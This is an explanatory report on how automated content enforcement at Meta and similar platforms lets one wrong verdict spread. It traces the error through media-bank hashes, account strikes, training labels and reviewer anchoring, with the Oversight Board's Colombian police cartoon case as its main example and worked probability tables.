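# When Automated Enforcement Treats Past Flags as Ground Truth: How One Mistaken Judgment Spreads

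## How past flags enter later decisions

Automated enforcement uses software to find rule violations and act on them. Social media platforms use it to remove banned images, banks to block suspicious payments, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. These systems usually draw on lists of material already removed, the history of the account or person, and models trained on many earlier decisions. If one of those decisions was wrong and its record doesn't mark it as doubtful, later decisions repeat the mistake. Those later decisions may also agree with one another, which makes the mistake look better supported than it did at first.

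### One post, from flag to record

In an invented example, a history teacher uploads a photograph of a 1930s propaganda poster for a lesson on how such posters worked. The platform bans praise of hateful organisations but allows teaching material about them. A classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, gives the photograph a high score for hateful content because of the emblem on the poster. The score produces a *flag*, a mark that an item, account or person may have broken a rule. A reviewer with a long queue sees the emblem, misses the caption and removes the post. The removal is a *verdict*, a decision on a case by a person or a machine, as clearing the post would also have been.

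The platform then stores the photograph with the answer "violation", called a *label*, to train or test a later system. The *ground truth* is what actually happened, or what the rule correctly required. Here the rule required the platform to leave the teacher's post alone, so the post was a *false positive*, a case flagged although nobody had broken a rule.

Real systems keep some of these stages apart. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate enforcement software determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. The distinctions are easy to lose in storage. An entry marked "violation" looks the same whether a panel of specialists or one hurried reviewer applied the label, unless the entry also includes its *provenance*, meaning who or what produced the label, when,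 on what evidence, and whether anyone checked it.

Machine-learning researchers often call the labels in their test set "ground truth". *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on decisions that people and algorithms make together, distinguishes the outcome an institution cares about from the proxy it records, such as a new arrest used to represent a new offence. Past decisions can influence both. For the poster, the outcome is whether the post broke the rule, and the proxy is the button the reviewer pressed. A model that matches 95% of these labels agrees with the reviewers 95% of the time, but the labels cannot show how often it is right about whether a post broke the rule.

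### The routes of inheritance

An *inherited verdict* is an earlier verdict that a later decision relies on without re-examining the case. The removal of the teacher's photograph can affect later decisions in four ways, and several may apply at once.

One way is through a list used to act on copies. The platform converts the photograph into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and stores it in a *media bank*. When a museum uploads the same poster, the software finds the match and removes the upload without anyone reading the museum's caption. The technique is widely available. Meta (2022) released a free tool, Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, that other companies can use to identify copies of images or videos and act on them in bulk. Even a correct match can lead to the wrong result, because it establishes only that two files are alike. Near matches add another problem, which Meta illustrates with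 a misleading health headline and an almost identical image in which two changed words make the headline accurate.

The verdict can also stay on the teacher's account as a strike, a mark that counts towards restrictions on the account. When she posts pictures of a class trip a month later, the strike affects them too, although they have nothing to do with the poster. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on wrongful removals in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). When Meta reversed those removals, it also had to reverse strikes and limits on account features.

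Past flags also enter later decisions through training. Meta's enforcement technology learns from reviewers' decisions, while some of TikTok's training labels come from other models. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes large models that label videos offline to train the smaller models that moderate the live platform. These labels do not trigger removals by themselves. TikTok also checks a sample of them and feeds back corrections from users' successful appeals.

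When past labels contain a consistent pattern of errors, the next model trained on them learns that pattern. A single wrong label has little effect in a training set of one to five million videos. Chen and colleagues' labelling agent wrongly marked 8.6% of innocent test videos as sexually suggestive overall, and 13.2% in the language group where it performed worst. Training on labels with that skew would tend to pass it on, although methods exist for correcting noisy labels.

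In the remaining route, whoever decides next sees the earlier verdict. When the teacher appeals, the second reviewer's screen already shows "removed: hateful organisation". *Anchoring* is the pull of an earlier score or verdict on a later judgment of the same or a similar case.

A machine can rely on precedent far more completely than a person would. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, that retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. Each retrieved case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label, and the votes decide the new case. The library's cases come from the moderation logs. Human moderators check a sample of each batch and can admit the batch even if they disagree with up to 5% of the sampled labels. But when a moderator corrects a stored label, the votes change immediately,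 without retraining.

### Clearances and missing outcomes

Decisions to clear content also affect later decisions. Suppose an admirer of the hateful organisation posts the same poster with a line of coded praise, and a reviewer lets it through. The Oversight Board notes that Meta's media banks can also hold non-violating content, and the software can then ignore every copy. A post that no one flagged may also enter the training data as an example of acceptable content, even though no one reviewed it.

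A related problem is *selective labels*, which are outcomes known only for the cases that someone earlier chose to examine or approve. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe it for bail hearings in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Medicine has an older version called verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong because only selected patients receive the definitive examination. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to work from 1983.

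In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) gives an example from his consulting work for a company working on very small loans. When the AI system would have refused an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. When the system would have approved an applicant whom the officer had refused, there was no loan and therefore no repayment record. Anywhere from none to all of these refused applicants might have repaid, and neither the company's existing records nor more of the same kind could narrow that range.

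The gap in the data also makes some mistakes easier to find than others. A lender sees its bad approvals as losses in its accounts, but a bad refusal harms the applicant and leaves no trace. An institution that learns only from such data can therefore discover that it was too lenient far more easily than that it was too harsh. In a fraud office the reverse may be true, since investigators learn most about the people they choose to investigate and little about the rest. A *random audit*, a full check of cases chosen by chance regardless of how the system rated them, fills the gap in either setting, provided the institution is willing to check people it has no reason to suspect or lend to people it would rather refuse.

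### Counting the same flag twice

An inherited flag is less reliable when violations are rare. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 (1%) break a rule. Its classifier flags 90% of the violating posts and 1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 900 violating posts and 990 of the 99,000 innocent ones, so only about 48% of its 1,890 flags are correct. This share is the classifier's *precision*.

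Before any flag, the odds that a post violates are 1 to 99. The chance of a flag is 0.90 for a violating post and 0.01 for an innocent one, so a flag multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. A second flag multiplies them by 90 again only if the second check is independent, meaning that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the second flag is a copy, it appears whenever the first one did, on violating and innocent posts alike, so it multiplies the odds by 1 / 1 and leaves them unchanged.

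| Evidence about the post | Odds that it violates | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/99 | 1% |
| One flag | 1/99 × 90 ≈ 0.91 | 48% |
| Two independent flags | 1/99 × 90 × 90 ≈ 82 | 99% |
| One flag and a copy of it | 1/99 × 90 × 1 ≈ 0.91 | 48% |
| One flag, then an independent clearance | 1/99 × 90 × (0.10/0.99) ≈ 0.09 | 8% |

A system that counts a copied flag as new evidence calculates a 99% chance that a flagged post is a violation, when the correct figure is 48%. By its estimate, about 23 of the 1,890 flagged posts are innocent, but the actual number is 990. The system's output doesn't show this error because both flags are in the file.

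Even partial copying makes a second reviewer's agreement weaker evidence. If the reviewer judges every case independently, agreement raises the probability that the flag is correct to 99%. If the reviewer follows the existing flag in one case out of ten and judges the rest independently, agreement raises it to 88%, and if the reviewer follows the flag half the time, to only 63%.

Both parts of the calculation have counterparts at TikTok. The best labelling method that Chen and colleagues tested on sexually suggestive videos had a precision of 88.5%, on a test set in which nearly half the videos broke the rule. If its error rates stayed the same but only one video in ten broke the rule, as in TikTok's training data, precision would drop to about 47%. The deployed system accepts only its most confident labels and sends the rest to people, which should recover some of the loss. Chen and colleagues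 also explain that they did not save more labour by letting two or three models vote because a second or third model usually gives the same label as the first. The models had not copied each other's answers, but they were alike enough to make the same mistakes, which has much the same effect on the calculation.

A single post can count several times in the Xiaohongshu library's voting rule, because several stored cases may be near-duplicates of it. Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can amplify correlated labelling errors and overwhelm a vote. When they raised the share of near-duplicates from zero to 75%, keeping the library at 40,000 cases, the system's score fell from 83.8 to 69.5. The score combines precision with the share of true cases found, averaged across risk levels. Part of the fall probably comes from lost variety, since the library then held only 17,240 distinct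 clusters of cases. The experiment does not separate this from the effect of repeated errors.

### Why institutions reuse verdicts

Without past flags, platforms would have to judge every item afresh, which is impossible at scale. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, too many for even thousands of reviewers to check. TikTok spends tens of millions of dollars a month on human labelling. A person takes 35 to 80 seconds to label a video, while the company's fastest labelling model takes under two. Using models for the cases they labelled with high confidence cut human labour by 27% to 85%, depending on the type of content, and the labels were at least as good as those from people working alone.

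Consistency is another reason. Two people who post the same picture in the same setting should get the same answer, but fresh judgment does not guarantee that, because human reviewers differ and language models vary from one run to the next. When Lu and colleagues used the general-purpose model GPT-6.1-sol to summarise posts for their system, the five closest precedents changed between runs for 11.6% of safe posts. With their own fixed model, the precedents never changed. This stability is worth having, but it applies equally to wrong precedents, so the teacher's poster would come down every time.

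The case for reusing past flags is strongest for material known to be illegal. A person whose intimate images circulate without consent should not have to argue the matter again for every copy. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, recognises in its *Statement* (2026) that the fear of the images resurfacing is part of the harm. In the United States, the Take It Down Act now requires reuse. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced the Act since May 19, 2026, and penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. The FTC also encourages platforms to share hashes with services such as StopNCII.org, so that other platforms can block an image that one has removed.

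Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommend hash matching for intimate image abuse, and Ofcom expected them to take effect in autumn 2026. How a platform should treat a match depends partly on whether the hash is "verified", meaning that somebody determined that the image was intimate image abuse when the hash entered the database. The first match with an unverified hash is only a reason for suspicion, and the platform should review the content. After that, the platform may treat further matches as illegal if it has enough confidence in the results of its matching technology. It should also have people review a suitable proportion of matches, and it should remove any hash it finds to be wrong.

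This seems a sensible compromise, but it depends heavily on the first review. If that reviewer errs, the later matches repeat the error, and even a hundred of them add no evidence for the original judgment.

### Errors that repeat and errors that grow

The wrong hash of the poster is a single error in one place, and it repeats. The more copies it removes, the greater the harm. Deleting the entry stops the error, but somebody still has to restore the posts and cancel the strikes.

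An error grows when a system's decisions produce the data it next learns from, a cycle called a *feedback loop*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) places records of past decisions and outcomes at the start of the process by which institutions build new predictive models. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of loop by the part of the process a decision affects. In one, the decision determines which cases enter the training data. An employer's algorithm learns about the skills of the people the employer hired, and a policing algorithm registers crime where officers patrol. In another, the decision alters the outcome. A lender that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely, and a default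 then enters the records as confirmation of the rating.

Feedback loops can amplify an error or correct it. Engineers call a loop reinforcing if it amplifies a disturbance and balancing if it dampens one, and Pagan and colleagues showed both effects in a simulated recommendation service with 1,000 users. In one run, users who received no recommendation left, newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed, and one group shrank from 504 members to 89. In another run, the service began by underestimating one group's interest in an item, but each round brought accurate new information about what users wanted, and the bias shrank to roughly zero. The bias shrank because this information came from outside the system's own guesses. Without such information, a loop can keep amplifying an error and send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate.

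This kind of growth is easy to miss because overall accuracy may be improving at the same time. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports experiments in which image classifiers were trained repeatedly on a mixture of ordinary data and data labelled by earlier models. The models became more biased towards the answer "dog", and the bias grew faster when model-made labels formed a larger share of the new data. Overall accuracy still rose, because the training set kept getting bigger. Deleting one bad entry would not have repaired the models, because by then the bias was spread across thousands of labels that earlier versions had produced.

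## One wrong entry in Meta's image bank: the Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because a reviewer had mistakenly added the same image to a media bank. The Oversight Board described the case in its September 2022 decision, after Meta fully answered 24 of its 26 questions. Because of that one entry, the software kept removing the cartoon even while Meta's reviewers were reversing almost every removal that users appealed.

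### How a media bank works

Meta's Media Matching Service compares the hashes of banked images with those of other images on the platform. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital-rights organisation that submitted a comment on the case, thinks the hashes are probably perceptual, which means they reflect how an image looks. Perceptual hashes still match after small changes such as a watermark or a rotation, but usually not after text is laid over the image. The software can't recognise anything that isn't already in the bank.

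Each hash belongs to a bank, and each bank covers one policy or part of one. The cartoon went into a bank for criminal organisations, which come under Meta's rules on dangerous individuals and organisations. Meta decides for each bank what happens when a post matches. The software can delete the post, put a warning screen over it, or ignore it if the bank holds approved material. It can also show the match to a person reviewing the post.

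Platforms can also set when a bank checks images. Some banks check them at upload and can block them before anyone sees them. Others also search existing posts, so a new entry can remove material from years earlier. That probably explains why Meta removed the cartoon after 16 months, even though only three people had viewed it and nobody had reported it.

The reviewers who handle Meta's everyday caseload choose which images to bank. In banks for dangerous organisations, two reviewers must agree before an image is added, which Meta calls Dynamic Multi-Review. How much this helps depends on why reviewers make mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 2% of harmless images for banking. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will both approve a given harmless image only once in 2,500 cases. But some images mislead most people. If 60% of reviewers would misread a particular drawing,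 two reviewers will both misread it 36% of the time, and three will all misread it 22% of the time. A violent parody of an official crest could easily be such a drawing, especially for reviewers who don't know the politics behind it.

### One cartoon and 215 appeals

The cartoon imitates the crest of the National Police of Colombia. Three figures in uniform hold batons over their heads and appear to kick and beat a fourth figure, who lies bleeding next to a book and a pencil. The cartoon's motto is "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta's regional team translated as "Baton and Kick". The user posted the cartoon as a comment on someone else's post.

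After the software removed the comment in January 2022, the user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but cited its policy on violence and incitement instead of its policy on dangerous organisations. Once the Board selected the case, Meta looked again, decided that the cartoon broke neither policy, and restored it about a month after the removal. The user told the Board that the cartoon reflected reality in Colombia and that the removal made no sense to them.

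Because of the same entry, Meta's software had removed the cartoon wherever else it found it. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%). The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost. Meta reversed all the other removals and the resulting account strikes only after the Board took the case.

The total number of removals is not public. Meta verified it through a lengthy process, then barred the Board from disclosing it, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board could say only that the number was significant and that the result was "extremely disproportionate" even for a company of Meta's size. The 215 appeals mean there were at least 215 removals. If one affected user in ten appealed, there were about 2,150, and if one in a hundred did, about 21,500.

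### Where the safeguards failed

Meta attributed the entry to a mistake by a human reviewer. The company's rule required a second reviewer to agree, so either two people misread the cartoon or it entered the bank without the second check. It is unclear from the Board's account which happened.

The user's appeal gave Meta another chance to catch the mistake. Meta dropped its original reason for the removal, that the cartoon supported a criminal organisation, but still upheld the removal. Before the Board's decision, the Center for Democracy & Technology had warned that moderators may judge a post differently if they know it matches banked material. That may have happened here, but the effect can't have been very strong in general, because reviewers sided with the user in 210 of the 215 appeals.

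The successful appeals should have led Meta to the bad entry, but each one restored a single post and left the hash in the bank, where it could remove the next copy. Far fewer than 210 successful appeals would have justified rechecking the entry. Suppose one bank entry in 100 is wrong, and reviewers reverse 80% of appealed removals caused by wrong entries but only 10% of those caused by correct ones. Each successful appeal then multiplies the odds that the entry is wrong by 0.80 / 0.10 = 8.

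| Successful appeals in a row | Odds that the entry is wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/99 | 1% |
| 1 | 8/99 ≈ 0.08 | 7% |
| 2 | 64/99 ≈ 0.65 | 39% |
| 3 | 512/99 ≈ 5.2 | 84% |
| 4 | 4,096/99 ≈ 41 | 98% |

These rates are invented, and real appeals would be weaker evidence because reviewers share some blind spots. An appeal can also succeed because of the user's caption, as when a reporter reposts a photograph of an attack that is in the bank. The image may still belong there, but if such appeals often succeed, a match should lead to human review instead of deletion.

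Meta had alarms for bad entries, one for banked content that went viral and another for banked content with many successful appeals. Both were active for this bank when Meta removed the user's comment. Around that time, the cartoon triggered an alert to Meta's engineering team. A month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed or removed the entry, and the software was still deleting copies by default. The Board could not tell whether the engineers had notified the people responsible for re-reviewing content, and Meta did not indicate when it would have dealt with the alert.

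With better statistics, someone might have checked the entry sooner. Meta usually audited banks one at a time and did not measure their accuracy for each policy. It told the Board that such figures were hard to produce because banks can target very specific rules and trigger different actions, and that it was working on a unified measure.

### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

Meta must comply with the Board's ruling on an individual post, but it only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations. The Board made three recommendations in this case and specified what would count as implementing each one.

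| Recommendation | What would count as implementation | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked content that draws many appeals, many of them successful | Tell the Board which appeal rates trigger a review, and confirm publicly that the process covers every bank of violating content | Accepted in part; marked complete in November 2023 |
| Limit the time it takes to remove harmless content from a bank after ordering a re-review | Set a target time, and give the Board data on progress over the next year | Accepted in part; still listed as long-term work in the report on late 2024 |
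| Publish error rates for mistakenly banked content, broken down by policy | Include the rates in Meta's regular enforcement report | Declined |

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (last updated June 2023), Meta replied that no single team ran its banks, so changes would have to be gradual. For some established banks, staff already identified content with a high appeal rate within 48 hours for possible re-review. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful ones is reasonable. A small number is the right starting threshold, by the calculation above. When a team finds an image harmless, it can also move the image to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies.

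In a separate update that May, Meta (2023) said that in some areas at least three reviewers now had to agree before content entered a bank. Teams also periodically removed misclassified content, and in some areas staff manually searched successful appeals for entries that might be wrong. Meta wanted to automate this work that year so that entries would be removed sooner after a successful appeal.

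That November, Meta (2023) declared the recommendation on reassessing banked content complete. It said a working group was standardising guidelines across banks, but its public entry did not state what appeal rates would trigger a review or confirm that every bank had a process for such reviews. Although Meta may have given the Board the rates privately, the public evidence supports "in part", the label Meta kept for its commitment, better than it supports "complete".

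In the second half of 2024, Meta reported a more concrete change, a new tool that detects when a banked image is matching a large volume of harmless content. The tool then suspends action on the image until somebody reviews it, which Meta expects its teams to do within 36 hours. This addresses the worst failure in the cartoon case, because a slow response no longer leads to more deletions. However, if the entry was correct, harmful copies can stay up during the wait. The 36-hour target covers only the review. Meta was still working on guidance for restoring posts that a bad entry had already removed, and the update included no data on how often teams met the target.

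The tool also relies on volume. A wrong entry that matches a dozen posts by an amateur theatre group is unlikely to cause a spike, and if the group doesn't appeal, Meta would probably need a clean-up or a random audit to find the entry.

In *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), the Oversight Board credited its recommendation on speed for the new tool. It asked for a similar system for symbols that Meta associates with hateful groups, some of which, like the Odal rune, people also use innocently. Meta replied, in a 2025 response with the same title, that the existing tool already covered all content in its banks for dangerous organisations, including symbols. That tool helps when a stored image contains the rune, but not necessarily when a reviewer spots the rune in a new photograph, because no bank entry is involved.

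Meta's refusal to publish error rates is harder to defend. The company argued that figures for individual banks could confuse readers without more context, and that matching is only one part of a larger system in which later steps may correct earlier mistakes. Later steps do matter when a match only sends a post to a reviewer, but when a match triggers automatic deletion, the later step is often an appeal, which happens only if the user requests it.

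Meta's objection to releasing the total for the cartoon was stronger, since one bad entry is weak evidence of how banks perform overall. But the recommended error rates would have supplied that context, particularly alongside the number of posts affected, which the Board also wanted published. Both figures are necessary. If 10 of a bank's 10,000 entries are wrong, its error rate is only 0.1%. If each correct entry removes 10 posts, while each wrong one is a popular, harmless image and removes 1,000, the wrong entries still account for 10,000 of the 109,900 removals, or about 9%.

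By the second half of 2025, Meta had launched the first version of a system to measure the precision of its enforcement and the effectiveness of its reviewers, and had promised to share performance data with the Board as the system matured. Since the system measures enforcement in general, its results might not show how much of the error comes from banks.

### Hashes shared between companies

Meta uses its banks on both Facebook and Instagram, so one entry can affect two services. Shared databases extend the same technique to many companies. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that includes Meta, runs one for terrorist material. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, GIFCT's 2021 transparency report said the database held 2.3 million hashes for 320,000 distinct images and videos. The database was limited to material linked to organisations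 and people on the United Nations sanctions list, or to livestreamed attacks.

Suppose the platform that wrongly removed the history teacher's propaganda poster shares the poster's hash through such a database. A second platform copies the hash and removes a museum's upload of the poster. The museum appeals and wins, and the second platform deletes its copy of the hash. Unless it also reports the mistake, the entry stays in the shared database, and a third platform keeps removing the poster. Worse, if the second platform had confirmed the match to the database before the museum appealed, the entry would appear to have the support of two companies, although only one reviewer had judged the poster.

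The cartoon was Meta's mistake in its own bank. The Center for Democracy & Technology also cites a larger failure inside Meta, which reported in early 2022 that it had restored more than 413,000 pieces of content after a bug in its matching technology wrongly flagged them. The Center asked how Meta's bank overlapped with GIFCT's database, but its comment contains no example of a wrong hash passing from one company to another. The Center also thought the cartoon probably would not have qualified for GIFCT's database. Given how sharing works, it is reasonable to fear that errors cross between platforms, but these cases don't show whether they do, or how often.

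The benefits of sharing are easier to see, at least for some material. Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, whatever the context, so a match with a known image is strong evidence that a company should remove the matching file. Meta and other companies use a hash-matching tool called PhotoDNA to find them. Speed also matters after an attack. When a gunman killed people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Meta added several versions of the attack video to a database so its software could find and remove copies. If every company had to find and judge each version for itself, the video would have more time to spread.

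Matching also helps victims. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2024) describes a case in which a user reported an explicit AI-made image of an Indian woman on Instagram. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without anyone reviewing it, and an appeal ended the same way. Meta removed the post and added the image to a bank only after the Oversight Board selected the case. From then on, the software could remove copies without waiting for another report, which might go unread.

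The argument for automatic removal is weaker when the same image can serve opposite purposes. One account may post a photograph of people killed in an attack as propaganda, while another posts it as evidence of a war crime. In May 2022, members of the United States Congress asked Meta to ensure that its moderation systems did not remove documentation of human rights violations in Ukraine. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommends automatic removal only for the most serious material, which breaks the rules in every context, and human review for everything else. It also recommends letting moderators challenge hashes they believe are wrong, and telling users when a match caused a removal so that they can appeal the bank entry as well as the removal of their post.

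## Strikes, bans and automated appeals at Meta, 2025 and 2026

A wrong strike can make the penalties for a user's unrelated posts harsher, while a wrong entry in a media bank leads only to the removal of copies of one image. In 2025 and 2026, Meta automated more of its enforcement, including reviews that might catch mistakes. Many users say they lost accounts unfairly during this period. It is often unclear whether a ban resulted from an old mistake or a new one.

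### How one strike changes later penalties

Meta doesn't give a strike for every removal. Under its *Counting strikes* rules, it considers how severe the violation was, its context and when the user posted the content. Meta doesn't count most violations in posts more than 90 days old, though for severe ones the limit is four years. If it removes several posts at once without notifying the user each time, it may count them as one strike. A strike can also count against a Facebook Page or group that the user manages. All strikes expire after a year.

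For most violations on Facebook, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike brings only a warning. Two to six strikes bring temporary limits on particular features, such as posting in groups. At seven strikes the user can't post or comment for a day, at eight for three days, at nine for seven days, and at ten or more for 30 days.

Suppose an amateur historian gets six strikes between January and June, all for war photographs that did break the rules on gore. In July he shares the history teacher's propaganda poster, and the software removes it because of the wrong entry in the media bank. He doesn't appeal. By October he has broken the rules three more times.

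| Month | Did the post break a rule? | Strikes and posting ban | Strikes and posting ban without the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | No (the poster) | 7 strikes, 1 day | 6 strikes, none |
| August | Yes | 8 strikes, 3 days | 7 strikes, 1 day |
| September | Yes | 9 strikes, 7 days | 8 strikes, 3 days |
| October | Yes | 10 strikes, 30 days | 9 strikes, 7 days |
| Total | | 41 days | 11 days |

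The wrong strike added one day to his penalties in July and a total of 30 days by October, because it moved every later penalty up a step. Anyone who looked at his record in October would see ten strikes, nine of them deserved, and would have little reason to go back to the poster.

If he had appealed in July and won, Meta would have removed the strike and the restriction so that they didn't count against him in future. Meta doesn't explain whether winning a later appeal would also shorten penalties that the mistaken strike had already lengthened.

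In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023) announced that Meta would rely less on quick posting restrictions and more on explaining removals, partly because of its own mistakes. More recently, Meta began letting users clear a first strike for some violations by completing a short lesson. Millions have done so, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*. The lesson lets users quickly clear an undeserved strike, but those who take it instead of appealing leave the original decision unchallenged. If the post later becomes training data, its label may still be wrong.

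Meta has not published how many strikes are wrong. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. It adds that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. But most posts are never candidates for removal, so precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more useful to a person with a strike. *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, from Particle.news, gives Meta's precision for the third quarter of 2025 as over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. There were at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

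If one strike in ten were wrong and the mistakes fell at random, an account with ten strikes would have a 65% chance of at least one being wrong (1 − 0.9^10). But mistakes probably cluster, because someone who posts satire or old propaganda will get more of them than someone who posts holiday photographs. Clustering leaves fewer accounts with a wrong strike, but those accounts are more likely to have several.

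### Bans that rest on earlier verdicts

Meta disables accounts that reach one threshold for standard strikes or a separate one for severe strikes, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Users would struggle to work out how close they are to a ban. Meta warns in *Disabling accounts* that it may remove an account, or stop it from posting for 30 days, after five strikes. The Board pointed out that this contradicts Meta's other page, where the 30-day penalty begins at ten strikes. A permanent ban triggered by a mistaken strike remains in place even after the strike expires at one year.

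Meta can also disable an account after a single severe violation, such as child sexual exploitation or a serious threat to someone's safety. Such a ban doesn't require strikes, but they can still influence it. When users report an account, Meta looks at the profile picture, the name, the strike history and a limited number of recent posts. If an old post is not among them, the reviewer may see the strike it received without seeing the post.

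Meta's *Account Integrity* policy lets the company disable an account because its owner has another account that Meta disabled, or because it has close links to a network that breaks the rules. Meta may also act against people who liked or saved violating content, or who belonged to a group that it removed for severe violations. A mistaken decision to remove a group can therefore lead Meta to penalize the group's members as well.

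TechIssuesToday reported that in 2025 Meta removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for child safety violations and another 500,000 "linked" accounts on Facebook and Instagram, almost four for each original account. The real error rate is unknown, but if 1% of the original bans were wrong and those accounts had the average number of links, 1,350 mistakes would have led to the removal of about 5,000 more accounts. There is a good reason to remove linked accounts, since a predator who loses one account can keep using the others.

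A wrongly banned person who opens a new account faces the same problem. Meta bans accounts created to get around an earlier removal, and the second ban can follow that rule even though the first was a mistake. The new account is a violation because of the first ban, so nobody has to look at the original posts again.

Past enforcement can also affect a model's decision without any fixed rule. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta's engineers built against scraping, the automated copying of data from a site. For each account, models predict how much abuse and how much lost normal use would follow from each possible response, such as doing nothing, setting a puzzle that is hard for bots, or blocking the account. The system then chooses the response with the best predicted balance. One possible input is how many times Meta blocked the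 account in the past 14 days, so blocking an innocent account last week may change the models' predictions about it this week.

That doesn't necessarily mean harsher treatment. The models learn from the results of earlier actions, and the system deliberately varies its choices to keep learning about alternatives. It cut scraping by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with older rules, with no measured harm to ordinary users. But the engineers saw signs that it was too harsh on people using the mobile website. The system could correct itself only for the kinds of harm they had set it to measure, and when they added another measure of harm to users, the loss of users fell by 68%.

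### The Oversight Board's first account case

Until 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on individual posts and could not hear appeals from people who had lost their accounts. Meta referred the first account case to the Board as a pilot. The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta had permanently disabled in 2025. The Board upheld the ban in June 2026.

The violations were clear. Two posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and the Board read them as credible threats to shoot her. Meta missed both at first, and the journalist had to complain to employees she knew. Meta found only a post calling her a "whore" in its first internal review, and found the threats in a second. It then banned the account and others linked to the same man, two of which had also targeted her.

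The account had nearly reached the threshold for an automatic ban. The Board examined five posts and agreed with Meta's decision to remove each of them. It also treated the account's many other strikes as a sign that the owner ignored warnings, apparently without examining the posts behind them. Relying on these earlier judgments made little difference, because the threats were enough for a ban and the Board had assessed them itself.

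The Oversight Board was much more critical of how Meta handles accounts in general, and found that the company had no clear framework for deciding which violations justify an immediate ban. It also criticised the lack of intermediate penalties on Instagram, where Meta doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules and only stops them from broadcasting live. That penalty has no effect on accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer, which can't broadcast live anyway. Meta had restricted the account in this case ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and the owner could keep posting throughout.

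This gap probably makes wrong strikes harder to catch. A Facebook user who can't post for a week has an obvious reason to appeal, but an Instagram user who never broadcasts may barely notice a strike, not appeal it, and learn how much it mattered only when a later one triggers a ban.

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, many from users who had lost accounts. Some users said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others had lost accounts after strangers broke into them. Many believed that no person had been involved, even in the appeal, and some said their appeals were refused within moments. A few had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, then lost those too because Meta forbids banned users from opening new accounts.

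The Board did not investigate these complaints one by one. People with a grievance were the most likely to write, and some of them may have broken the rules, so the comments can't show how often Meta bans people by mistake. The complaints about replacement accounts are still informative because they match a rule that Meta has published. If the first bans were wrong, those users would be clear cases of an inherited verdict. For most of the others, a new mistake followed by a poor appeal would explain the complaint just as well.

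Since the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles instead of formal recommendations. One was that an appeal is useless if it sends the same information through the same automated process again. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, went further, calling for mandatory human review before a permanent ban. They limited this to established accounts run by people, because one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second and no company could review them all by hand.

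### Language models as reviewers

While the Board was considering the case, Meta was shifting review work from people to AI. In March 2026, it announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement and offer an AI assistant for account problems. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to raise that share to at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year.

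Meta says that in tests since March, its models have made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports much larger gains for adult sexual solicitation, with more than twice as many violations found and over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta compares each model with its most experienced reviewers before using it, so an "error" in these tests may mean a disagreement with those reviewers. Some employees have warned that the rollout is too fast and has too little oversight.

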